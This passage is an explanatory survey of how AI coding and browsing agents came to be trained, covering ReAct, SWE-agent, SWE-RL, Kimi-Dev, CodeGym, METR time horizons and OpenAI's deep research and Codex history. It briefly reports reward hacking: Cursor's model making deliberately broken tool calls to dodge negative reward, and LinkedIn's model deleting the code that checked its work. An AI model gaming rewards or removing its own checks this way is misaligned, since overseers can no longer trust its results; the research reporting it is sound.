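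A model trained in only one scaffold can become dependent on it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists this overfitting among the main problems of training on long tasks. The developers tried to avoid it by varying the scaffold during RL, including the format of the tools, the layout of the context and the order of events.

A sandbox has no real users, however closely it copies the product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and describe how Cursor began training Composer on real sessions. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from customers' interactions with it and converts their reactions into rewards. After updating the model, it runs its benchmarks to check for any serious decline and then releases the new version.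 The cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the customer's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor had at first thrown out examples with invalid tool calls, a mistake similar to the problem with discarded loops at Nebius. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

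With this method, a customer's session is also a training episode. The model acts in the customer's own project, where the developers can't wipe its changes and start again from a clean copy.

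## Can training without agent tasks still produce an agent?

Putting an existing model in a loop with instructions and tools can be enough to make an agent. Several research groups have also found that training on single answers prepares a model for longer work. If it prepares the model well enough, a team could produce a capable agent without training it on any agent tasks.

### ReAct and AutoGPT: agents made by prompting

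*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turned a language model into an agent without changing its weights. It prompted PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, with one to six worked examples. Each example recorded how a person had done a similar task, as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. The model continued in the same format, and software carried out the actions it wrote. A thought had no effect outside the prompt, but it gave the model a plan or a reminder to follow in later steps.

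One test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". Some chores take more than 50 steps. PaLM completed 71 per cent of the tasks with the best of six prompts and 57 per cent on average. Without the thoughts, its best score was 45 per cent. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task, reached 37 per cent at best. In WebShop, a simulated online store, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40.0 per cent of the time. A model trained with imitation and RL did so 28.7 per cent of the time, and human experts did so 59.6 per cent of the time.

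The ALFWorld comparison somewhat overstates prompting's advantage. Yao and colleagues mention an earlier project that fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and did much better than BUTLER. They left it out of the comparison because the model had been trained on all the task types together. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces prompting's success in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results.

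Prompting also worked badly on smaller models. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with any of three simpler prompts. The paper popularized making agents by prompting, but it also contained an early case of training models to imitate agent trajectories. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of them.

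*Auto-GPT* brought the idea to a wide audience in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks and work through them with tools for browsing the web and managing files. Its developer, Significant Gravitas, wrote that the program "chains together LLM 'thoughts', to autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

It rarely lived up to that description. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) found that GPT-4 in a loop like AutoGPT's outperformed models trained by imitation for particular decision-making tasks. But *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) lists getting stuck in loops as one of AutoGPT's main problems, especially on complex or ambiguous tasks. The testers in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) saw agents get stuck in loops often enough to make it a formal reason for ending a run. Their GPT-4 agents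 could operate Amazon's cloud service from the command line and correct some of their own errors, but they also tried commands that didn't exist.

The newer GPT-4o had the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in 100 trials on tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud account, the model completed some of the steps but none of the tasks.

### SWE-agent: the same weights with better tools

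Much of the early progress came from changing the software around the model. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues observed in *SWE-agent* (2024) that command lines and code editors suit people better than they suit language models. For example, a person can skim past irrelevant output, while a model has to process all of it. They therefore designed a set of commands for models and tested it on SWE-bench, the collection of GitHub issues. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo did on a 300-task subset with three setups.

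| Setup | Tasks solved (%) | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer, based on files chosen by a search program | 2.67 | $0.13 |
| An agent with an ordinary Linux command line | 11.00 | $1.46 |
| An agent with SWE-agent's commands | 18.00 | $1.67 |

The model's weights were the same in every row. SWE-agent solved 12.47 per cent of the 2,294 tasks in the full benchmark, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best earlier system, which wrote a single answer.

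Small details of the interface had large effects. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and its editing command rejects any change that introduces a syntax error. The score on the 300 tasks fell from 18.0 to 12.7 per cent when the viewer showed whole files, to 15.0 without the syntax check, and to 10.3 without the editing command. The model solved only 12.0 per cent of the tasks with a search tool that displayed matches one by one, as many editors do, compared with 15.7 per cent with no special search tool. It tended to go through all the matches until it ran out of money or context.

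These agents were still fragile. In just over half of its attempts at the full benchmark's tasks, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the syntax check rejected. The chance of eventually making a successful edit was 90.5 per cent at first, but fell to 57.2 per cent after one failure. Successful attempts at a task took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 21 on average, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

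The commands could not turn every model into an agent, either. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46 per cent of the full benchmark with an interface developed for GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder did poorly. One reason was that Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens at once. By 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 was solving 72.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in a similar agent loop, according to figures in *Kimi-Dev*. Verified is a different set of tasks, but a gap that large suggests the models had improved much more than the loops.

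It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo was trained without agent tasks. OpenAI released it after the June 2023 update that taught GPT-4 to call functions, and never published its training data. PaLM is a clearer example because it came out before tool calling was a standard part of training, but the tasks Yao and colleagues gave it were much easier than repairing real software.

### SWE-RL: learning to fix bugs without running any code

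In 2024, some models did better on SWE-bench with a workflow than with an agent loop. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for GPT-4o, which solved 23.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, an agent loop, and 38.8 per cent with Agentless, a workflow. In Agentless, the model names the files that probably contain the fault, then writes several patches and tests, and software chooses a patch. Each step needs only one answer from the model, so developers can train the model on these steps with single-turn RL.

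Wei and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each prompt contained a GitHub issue and the full text of the files that the project's developers had changed, plus some related files that they had left alone. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote its changes in one reply. Nobody ran the code. A reply in the wrong format earned −1, and any other reply earned a score for how closely its patch resembled the developers' patch. A standard Python function calculated the score:

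similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

If each patch is 100 characters long and 80 characters match, the reward is 0.8.

This reward is easy to compute because no one has to get thousands of old projects running again. But it can penalize a correct answer. A model could repair the averaging function by returning 0 early for an empty list, or by adding a condition to the existing line. Both versions pass the tests, but the one that looks less like the developers' fix gets a lower reward. A stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, stayed close to zero throughout training, and the model learned less from it.

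The trained model solved 41.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in a simplified version of Agentless. It wrote 500 patches for each task, and the workflow chose one partly by running tests the model had also written. In a simpler comparison, each model received the right files and wrote a single patch. The RL-trained model solved 34.8 per cent of the tasks, a version trained by imitation solved 29.6 per cent, and the original Llama solved 5.4 per cent. The original Llama used the required format for its changes only 12.2 per cent of the time, so much of the improvement over the original probably came from learning the format.

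Wei and colleagues then tested the models on five skills that the RL had not targeted.

| Skill | Benchmark | Original | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries | BigCodeBench-Hard | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Predicting a program's output | CRUXEval-O | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

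The paper's abstract describes improvement on all five, but the score for using libraries didn't change. The mathematics scores in the table come from lenient marking, which accepts answers in more than one format. The gain was 2.8 points under lenient marking and 10.5 under strict marking, so most of the larger gain came from following the answer format. The biggest improvement was in predicting what a program will do, where imitation helped almost as much.

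So training on one kind of bug fix improved some of the five other skills tested and harmed none. But each test required only a single answer, so the results don't show whether the model could open files, read an error message and change its approach. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the fixed workflow prevented their model from learning through interaction, and planned to add agentic RL.

### Kimi-Dev: from workflow to agent

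Moonshot, working with several universities, tested the next step directly. *Kimi-Dev* describes a model that learned to fix bugs in a fixed workflow and then became an agent through a small amount of imitation. The researchers started with the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and trained it in four stages:

1. mid-training on about 150 billion tokens of GitHub changes and synthetic data
2. imitation of step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1
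3. RL on writing patches and tests
4. imitation of 5,016 agent trajectories

The RL stage was single-turn. Each prompt gave the model an issue and the full contents of the relevant files, and the model replied with either a patch or a test. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed the project's own tests, and a test earned 1 if it failed on the original code and passed once the developers' fix was in place. This stage included no practice in finding the right files because the model was already good at it after the first two stages.

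After the third stage, the model solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified using a workflow in which it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each task, and software ran the tests on the patches to select one. With one patch and one test per task, it solved 48.0 per cent.

The fourth stage used a public dataset of trajectories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced while fixing artificial bugs. The resulting agent could take up to 100 turns. It solved 48.6 per cent of the tasks in one attempt, about the same as the workflow with one attempt and close to the 49.0 per cent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had achieved in October 2024.

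The agent could also solve some tasks that the workflow could not. In one, a change to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had given certain objects an attribute they shouldn't have had, because a distant parent class was missing a line. The workflow has to choose a file before any code runs, and it chose the wrong one in all 40 attempts. The agent wrote a short script to reproduce the problem, tried a fix, ran the script again and found that the attribute was still there. It then wrote a second script to list every parent class, which revealed the one with the missing line. Agents built from the three earlier versions of the model also saw that their first fix had failed, but they never found the right file.

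To see what each stage contributed, the researchers made agents from four versions of the model: the original Qwen, and the model after mid-training, after imitation of reasoning, and after RL. They fine-tuned each version on between 100 and 5,016 of Claude's trajectories. The original needed all 5,016, or about 400 million tokens, to reach its best single-attempt score. The RL version matched that score with 100 trajectories, or about 8 million tokens.

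The RL version also made better use of long episodes. When the researchers raised the limit on the number of turns, the original model's agent gained little after about 50 turns, the mid-trained one after about 60, and the version that had imitated reasoning after about 70. The RL version was still improving beyond 70 turns. This may be because reconsidering an answer within a long chain of thought is good practice for reconsidering it after a failed test.

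### Did Kimi-Dev really learn without agent tasks?

These results suggest that a team could train a model almost entirely on single answers and turn it into an agent at the end, although the details of the mid-training data weaken that conclusion.

About 10 billion tokens of the data were synthetic agent interactions, and the researchers repeated the synthetic data four times, so these interactions made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. To create them, the researchers gave another version of Qwen2.5 tools for opening and searching files and had it look for the source of a bug. They then added the developers' real changes as if the agent had made them, and used each commit message (a programmer's note explaining a change) as the agent's reasoning. In some interactions, they had the agent open a wrong file and then write that it needed no changes.

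No code ran in these interactions, and the model received no reward for them, but it was trained on many examples of an agent calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The researchers masked only the initial instructions, so the model learned to predict the agent's actions and also the tools' results, which agentic RL normally masks.

The mid-trained version had learned from all of this data but hadn't yet been trained to imitate reasoning or gone through RL. It did worse than the two later versions when trained on very few of Claude's trajectories, but had roughly caught up by 200. Much of the advantage over the original Qwen therefore came from mid-training. The experiment can't separate the effects of the agent interactions and the ordinary bug fixes, because the researchers didn't train a version without the interactions.

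RL alone did not prepare the model to act as an agent either. When the researchers ran each version as an agent without further training, the RL version did worse than the version just before it. They suggest that RL had fitted the model too closely to the workflow's input and output format. After both versions were trained on a few agent trajectories, the RL version did better, so RL had probably improved the underlying skill but made it harder to use in a new setting.

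Most of the RL version's advantage came from writing a better first fix. Another model, Kimi K2, marked the point in each trajectory where the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet tested it. Across three attempts at each of the 500 tasks, the first fix was already correct in 484 cases for the original Qwen's agent and 605 for the RL version's. Continuing to work added 94 successes for the original and 113 for the RL version. Better first fixes therefore account for 121 of the RL version's 140 extra successes. The measure is rough, since the later work included writing tests as well as correcting mistakes. But it suggests that single-turn training mainly transferred the ability to write a correct patch, and did less for the ability to respond to results.

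On unfamiliar work (newer GitHub issues and projects in other programming languages), the RL version did better than the original when both had few trajectories to imitate. Here too, its lead shrank with more trajectories.

### Skills that did not move between two similar environments

Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn found that a skill may not transfer from one agent environment to another, although this should be easier than transferring from a workflow to an agent. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, they trained Qwen3-32B to repair about 1,000 of the company's own failed software builds, most of which had failed because of outdated or conflicting dependencies.

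The two environments had the same ten tools. The full one resembled LinkedIn's deployed system, allowed 50 tool calls, retried after failures and used a language model to check that a fix had not weakened the tests. It was too slow for RL, so the simplified one allowed 30 tool calls, started each episode with a single error and omitted the language model check.

Imitation training in the full environment used just 311 trajectories, from GPT-4.1 and from Qwen3-32B itself. It brought Qwen to 12.3 per cent in that environment, not significantly different from GPT-4.1's 15.1. The same training brought no improvement in the simplified environment. Zhu and colleagues then applied RL to the imitation-trained model in the simplified environment, where it then scored 24 per cent on the test problems, compared with 17 for the original Qwen. In the full environment, however, the RL-trained model was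 only marginally better than the original, so RL seems to have erased most of its gain from imitation there.

After RL, 71 per cent of the model's tool calls ran a build and 14 per cent upgraded a dependency. This strategy is sensible for these repairs, but narrow. With three times as much training, the success rate rose to 65 per cent because the model had learned to delete the code that checked its work.

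This small study covered one company's build failures and did not test whether training on single answers transfers to agents. But it does show that two environments with the same tools can still differ enough that training in one helps little in the other. Kimi-Dev's agent, by contrast, learned from trajectories in a standard scaffold, and its main test used a scaffold of the same kind.

### Turning programming problems into tool-use tasks

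A skill may transfer better if the model learns it in many different environments. To improve transfer this way, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance converted ordinary programming problems into tasks that a model solves by calling tools (Du, Gong et al., 2026, *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*).

In one CodeGym problem, the model must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. Normally it would write a program, but here it can't see the list and must use three tools instead. One returns the list's length and the target, one returns the number at a given position, and one submits the answer. The model might check the middle of the list, move left, compare two neighbours and submit the closer one. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

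A language model did these conversions. It also wrote programs to try to solve each new task with the tools, so the researchers could discard tasks that no program solved. This left 13,000 environments, and a typical solution took 44 tool calls. The researchers then trained several models with GRPO and tested them on other tasks, including customer service for an airline and a shop, the household game from ReAct, logic puzzles and general knowledge. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they also compared RL with two kinds of imitation.

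| Training | New CodeGym tasks (%) | Average of six other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitation of the automatic solutions | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| RL | 81.0 | 49.6 |

RL raised the model's score in the online shop from 41.4 to 54.4 per cent and in the household game from 66.8 to 80.8 per cent, though neither involves programming. Du and colleagues attribute this to better planning before each action. The table only partly supports their claim that RL generalizes and imitation doesn't. Imitating the automatic solutions, which contain no reasoning about what to do next, didn't help the model on other tasks, but imitating a stronger model produced about three quarters of RL's gain.

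The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained only 2.8 points on average. After a poor result, it often repeated the call with identical arguments, much as AutoGPT had.

CodeGym is a form of agent training, even though it is built from the same kind of problem that earlier researchers used to train models to give single answers. It hides information in each problem, so the model has to retrieve each piece with a tool. Du and colleagues compared RL with imitation rather than with single-turn RL on the original problems, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on the tools.

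### How much agent data a model needs

More capable models apparently need less training on agent tasks to become agents. In RLEF, still the best direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn RL, training on single answers gave the larger model a little under half of the multi-turn gain and the smaller model almost none. Similarly, in ReAct, the largest PaLM model needed only a few examples in its prompt, while the smaller ones needed training on thousands of trajectories.

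The number of agent trajectories needed can be small. Kimi-Dev needed 100 to match the best that the original Qwen achieved with 5,016, and LinkedIn's model nearly matched GPT-4.1 after 311. But these counts exclude the training behind the trajectories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced all of Kimi-Dev's, was already a strong agent that scored 62.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. A hundred successful trajectories are easy to collect only with a model that can produce them. The Nebius researchers, who did not copy a stronger agent, needed thousands of their own model's successes.

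Knowledge of the work itself, such as how to recognize a fault and write a correct patch, transfers best from single-answer training to agent tasks. Agent data teaches the model to use a particular set of tools, to continue sensibly after a failure and to stop at the right time, and these habits can be specific to the environment where it learned them. A capable model can act as an agent without such data, though the early examples were unreliable. None of these experiments produced a strong agent from a model known to have been trained without agent data.

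## When did the developers themselves begin to speak of training agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish training recipes as detailed as those from Nebius or Moonshot, so outsiders often have to guess. In a 2025 talk on the AI Engineer website, Will Brown said he suspected that Claude worked well with coding tools because Anthropic had applied RL to very similar coding work. The evidence from inside the two companies is mainly launch announcements, safety documents and staff interviews, along with an internal OpenAI document that Reuters saw in 2024. Most of it concerns OpenAI, and it is most complete for the company's deep research product.

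### How OpenAI trained deep research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) called it the company's "next agent", after Operator, which controlled a web browser and had come out two weeks earlier.

About three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford described how the project began in an interview with the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. She placed the start "maybe around a year ago", or about February 2024, when OpenAI was having success with models that think before they respond, mostly in mathematics and science. Fulford and a colleague, Yash Patil, thought the same kind of training could produce models capable of longer tasks, and they chose online research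 because so many people do it. The team began training models on browsing tasks with "the same methods that we use to train reasoning models".

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document, describes how OpenAI created new browsing tasks and used RL to teach the model to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run Python code in a sandbox. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. A second model reasoned about each response before grading it against the answer or the rubric.

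A task might be to find the one episode of an obscure television series in which a certain event happens. The model searches, opens a page, finds nothing useful and tries different words. When it names an episode, a second model, the grader, checks the name against the known answer. A request for a report on the electric bicycle market has no single right answer, so the grader might check whether the report covers prices, the main manufacturers and recent sales. In both cases the reward depends on the grader's judgement, so it is less strictly verifiable than a unit test.

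Deep research uses much the same browsing actions that OpenAI taught WebGPT in 2021. But OpenAI credits RL with deep research's core browsing skills, while the best version of WebGPT used no RL. Deep research also started from a far stronger model, an early version of o3, the successor to o1.

Deep research scored 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, compared with 9.1 per cent for o1. However, deep research could browse and run Python during the test and was based on a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the browsing training contributed. Fulford attributed much of the product's analytical ability to o3 itself.

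Josh Tobin, who led the product with Fulford, compared this method with the usual way of building agents. At an earlier startup, Tobin had worked with graphs of operations, in which a language model handled some steps but a person set the overall sequence. This produced prototypes quickly, but they failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation and nobody had trained the models to make the decisions the graph required. In deep research, the model chooses each step, and OpenAI trains it directly on the kind of task that users will give it. Tobin still recommended human-written rules for firm limits, such as a database that the model must never touch.

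Tobin called both kinds of system agents, although Anthropic's guide for developers would class the graphs as workflows. The comparison also leaves out systems such as ReAct and SWE-agent, in which the model chooses its own steps without a human-written graph but has none of the end-to-end training for the task that Tobin recommends. By May 2025, the summary of another Tobin interview, TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025), described OpenAI's approach as a shift from simple workflows to reasoning models trained with RL for multi-step tasks.

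### What OpenAI called the work in 2024

Reporting from the time supports Fulford's date. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), published in July, described an internal document that the agency had seen in May. Strawberry was the project that led to o1. The document set out a plan for Strawberry models to browse the web on their own and do what OpenAI already called "deep research", using a "CUA", or computer-using agent. It also mentioned long-horizon tasks, in which a model must plan ahead and take a series of actions over an extended period. According to the document, OpenAI was creating, training and evaluating models on a "deep-research" dataset.

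The name, the aim and some kind of training data therefore existed about nine months before the product and four months before OpenAI released o1. But Reuters could not determine what was in the dataset, and its source called the plan a work in progress. The data might have been examples to imitate rather than tasks with rewards.

Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati gave a different impression of the project in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* (2024), reporting that researchers hoped to release Strawberry as part of a chatbot that autumn. The two reports are compatible, since a company can sell a model as a better chatbot while training later versions to browse.

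OpenAI's own scale of progress made agents seem further away. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents ("systems that can take actions"), innovators and organizations. In July 2024, company leaders told staff that OpenAI's systems were at the first level and close to the second. On this scale, agents were still two levels away, even though employees were already preparing data for one. The scale ranks what finished systems can do, so it gives little indication of what a company is training. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reports that OpenAI still placed itself at the threshold of the second level after o1 came out. By then it was recruiting for a multi-agent research team and, according to The Information, had been working on two types of agents.

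### From competition mathematics to a team called "Agents"

The reasoning methods that Fulford's team borrowed came largely from work on mathematics. Hunter Lightman described that work soon after o1's release in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He had spent most of his about two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics. A model trained with the new method scored higher than any of the specialized systems the researchers had built before. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach.

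Lightman and the other two researchers presented this as teaching a model to reason. They compared it with game-playing systems that play better with more time to think. But Lightman also mentioned that o1 had already written a couple of pull requests for OpenAI's own code, and that "in some ways, it is acting like a software engineer".

In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that Lightman's mathematics team, MathGen, had been central to OpenAI's reasoning models. It also said that OpenAI had formed a team called "Agents", under Daniel Selsam, to build on the early Strawberry results, and that this team's work became part of o1. According to TechCrunch, the company did not at first separate reasoning models from agents. OpenAI's published credits for o1 fit this account. They list Lightman and Selsam as foundational contributors, and also list Alexander Wei, who told Scientific American that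 he was on MathGen when preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

If TechCrunch is right, some OpenAI researchers were on an agents team while working on a model that could not use tools and that the company sold as a reasoner. The team's name reflected what OpenAI hoped the models would eventually do, so we can't tell from it whether the training tasks at the time were mathematics problems or websites.

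### Tool calls inside o3's reasoning

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that researchers had wanted to give o1 tools while training it. This was hard to implement, and McGrew put the delay at about six months. The result was o3, which can call tools in the middle of its chain of thought.

When OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, it said it had used RL to teach them both how and when to use tools. For example, if a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can search for data from public utilities, write Python code to make a forecast and draw a graph. If a search turns up something unexpected, it can search again. This kind of training has a horizon of more than one step and meets the definition of agentic RL in the survey by Zhang, Geng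 and colleagues.

OpenAI nevertheless called o3 a reasoning model and "a step toward a more agentic ChatGPT". In the training section of the safety document for the two models, OpenAI described RL that teaches models to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognize mistakes, but did not mention tools. Someone who read only that section could think the models were trained the same way as o1. An engineer might well have seen it that way too, because a tool call in this format is a short interruption in a long piece of reasoning.

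The same announcement introduced Codex CLI, a program that runs on a user's own computer and lets models such as o3 edit code there. OpenAI called this scaffold a "coding agent", though it released o3 itself that day as a reasoning model.

### codex-1 and the habits of professional programmers

A month later, in May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* announced a "software engineering agent" that works for 1 to 30 minutes in its own sandbox. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained with RL on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments". The training aimed to make the model write code in the style human programmers prefer, follow instructions precisely and keep running tests until they pass. OpenAI repeated this description in a safety document and added that the software cuts off internet access before the model starts work.

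In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, Hanson Wang, who helped train codex-1, described it as o3 with additional RL. o3 was already very good at programming contests, but its code often wasn't fit to merge into a real project. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared the extra training to a graduate's first three years in a job. The model learned to describe a change clearly, match the style of the existing code and show that it had tested its work.

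Building the environments was one of the main difficulties. Wang and Embiricos hoped to train on code from a startup that OpenAI had acquired, but found that it had no unit tests. The team had to create environments that were both realistic and checkable. OpenAI then used the same environments and container system for customers, much as Cursor did with Composer.

These accounts suggest that agent training probably began before codex-1. Its starting model had already learned to use tools through RL, and much of what the new training added was professional polish. The product was new because it took a whole task and did it on a separate computer, whereas earlier coding assistants worked alongside a programmer. OpenAI reused the Codex name from its 2021 code-completion model, so the name is a poor guide to the product's technical history.

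### Computer use at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic was three months ahead of OpenAI in releasing a model that could operate a computer. According to PPC Land, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained this ability on 22 October 2024, and the work built on earlier research into tool use and images. Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude on only a few basic programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. How quickly the skill carried over to other programs surprised the researchers. Claude could turn a written request into a series of steps, and it sometimes corrected itself and retried when something went wrong.

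An Anthropic engineer could have described that training quite accurately as teaching a model to use a calculator, but anyone who heard this would have had little reason to expect that it would lead to autonomous agents.

OpenAI's counterpart, Operator, has several possible starting dates. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, traced the project to about 2017, when OpenAI released World of Bits, a platform for training RL agents to use websites with a mouse and keyboard. The later project's code name was "World of Bits 2". Chu also said that the team had spent two or perhaps three years getting a model to complete basic tasks, which it had to do before RL could work. McGrew gave another date, recalling a computer-use project from before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. One of its members went to Anthropic,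 and another went on to develop Operator.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in a product called ChatGPT agent. Edward Sun, a member of its team, said they had trained it with the same technique as o1. The team gave the model a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal and other tools on one virtual machine, and rewarded it for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently. They did not tell it when to use each tool.

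### Project dates and public labels

| Project | Earliest sign of the work | First public description |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | before Anthropic's founders left, by 2021 (McGrew), with roots in 2017 (Chu) | agent, January 2025 |
| Deep research | about February 2024 (Fulford), and by May 2024 (Reuters) | agent, February 2025 |
| o3's tool use | wanted during o1's training, before September 2024 (McGrew) | reasoning model, April 2025 |
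| codex-1 | extra RL on top of o3 (Wang) | software engineering agent, May 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | a few months before release (Chu) | agent, July 2025 |

OpenAI publicly called deep research an agent about a year after starting work on it, and Operator at least three years after starting work on that. By the time of ChatGPT agent, the company already had a method and two teams in place, and the gap had shrunk to months. OpenAI did not use "agent" as the main label for o3.

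Including WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2021 as a system for answering questions, would make the gap even wider. Fulford's account of deep research starts with the success of reasoning models, so it explains when the method became good enough for a product but not when OpenAI first trained a language model to act.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Fulford's date is the best supported because Reuters had seen the document long before there was a product to promote. But "maybe around a year ago" could refer to the decision to start, the first dataset or the first training run. Fulford also mentioned an early demo but did not say whether the model behind it had been specially trained. Tobin rejoined OpenAI only about six months before the interview and said the origin was "before my time", so Tobin's account is useful mainly for the reasons behind the method.

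McGrew's recollections go back further, but they probably make the history look tidier than it was. McGrew said that the path from GPT-3 to models that use computers was fairly obvious inside OpenAI in 2020. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined about a year earlier, expected progress to come from robotics and said that the reasoning approach was "definitely not obvious to me for the longest time". Noam Brown, another o1 researcher, agreed that the route had been unclear but said that the leadership had always believed in the general direction. McGrew may be describing the leadership's view accurately, but ordinary researchers at the time did not necessarily share it.

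The speakers were also talking informally, so dates from these conversations may be inaccurate. In the interview about ChatGPT agent, for example, Chu estimated that training had used "thousands of VMs, maybe" (virtual machines), while Sun said the team had set up hundreds of thousands at once.

Most of these interviews promoted products that OpenAI had just launched, and "agent" had become a selling point. When Sequoia's hosts asked which kind of application would take off in 2025, Tobin and Fulford both said agents. Fulford later admitted that the name of ChatGPT agent was "so vague", and said the team had partly wanted to see what people would use it for. The system cards are more reliable about the training because they list tasks, tools and graders. They can still leave things out, as o3's did.

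Secrecy limited what even insiders could have said. Reuters' source said that how Strawberry worked was a closely guarded secret even within OpenAI. Fulford's team knew in early 2024 that it was training models to browse, but other employees may have known only that the company was working on reasoning.

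## Does a model's behaviour show when it became an agent?

When training records are secret or ambiguous, researchers can still test the models. If agents behave differently from assistants, the difference might appear partway through a series of models or partway through the training of one. Researchers have measured how much work models can do on their own and, more recently, whether models adjust their behaviour to suit whatever scores them.

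### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of a training episode is instead measured in turns. A model might take five minutes and forty turns to do a task that takes a person an hour.

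The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to predict the chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

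Suppose a model has a time horizon of five hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 77 per cent chance of success on a 75-minute task, 23 per cent on a 20-hour task, and 80 per cent on a task of about one hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as the half-life in the title implies, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon.

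Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. In early 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Its author had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and a month later thought this was too low. METR's tasks will soon be too short for such models, if they aren't already. METR (2026) reported in March that it had about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours.

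### A curve with no obvious starting point

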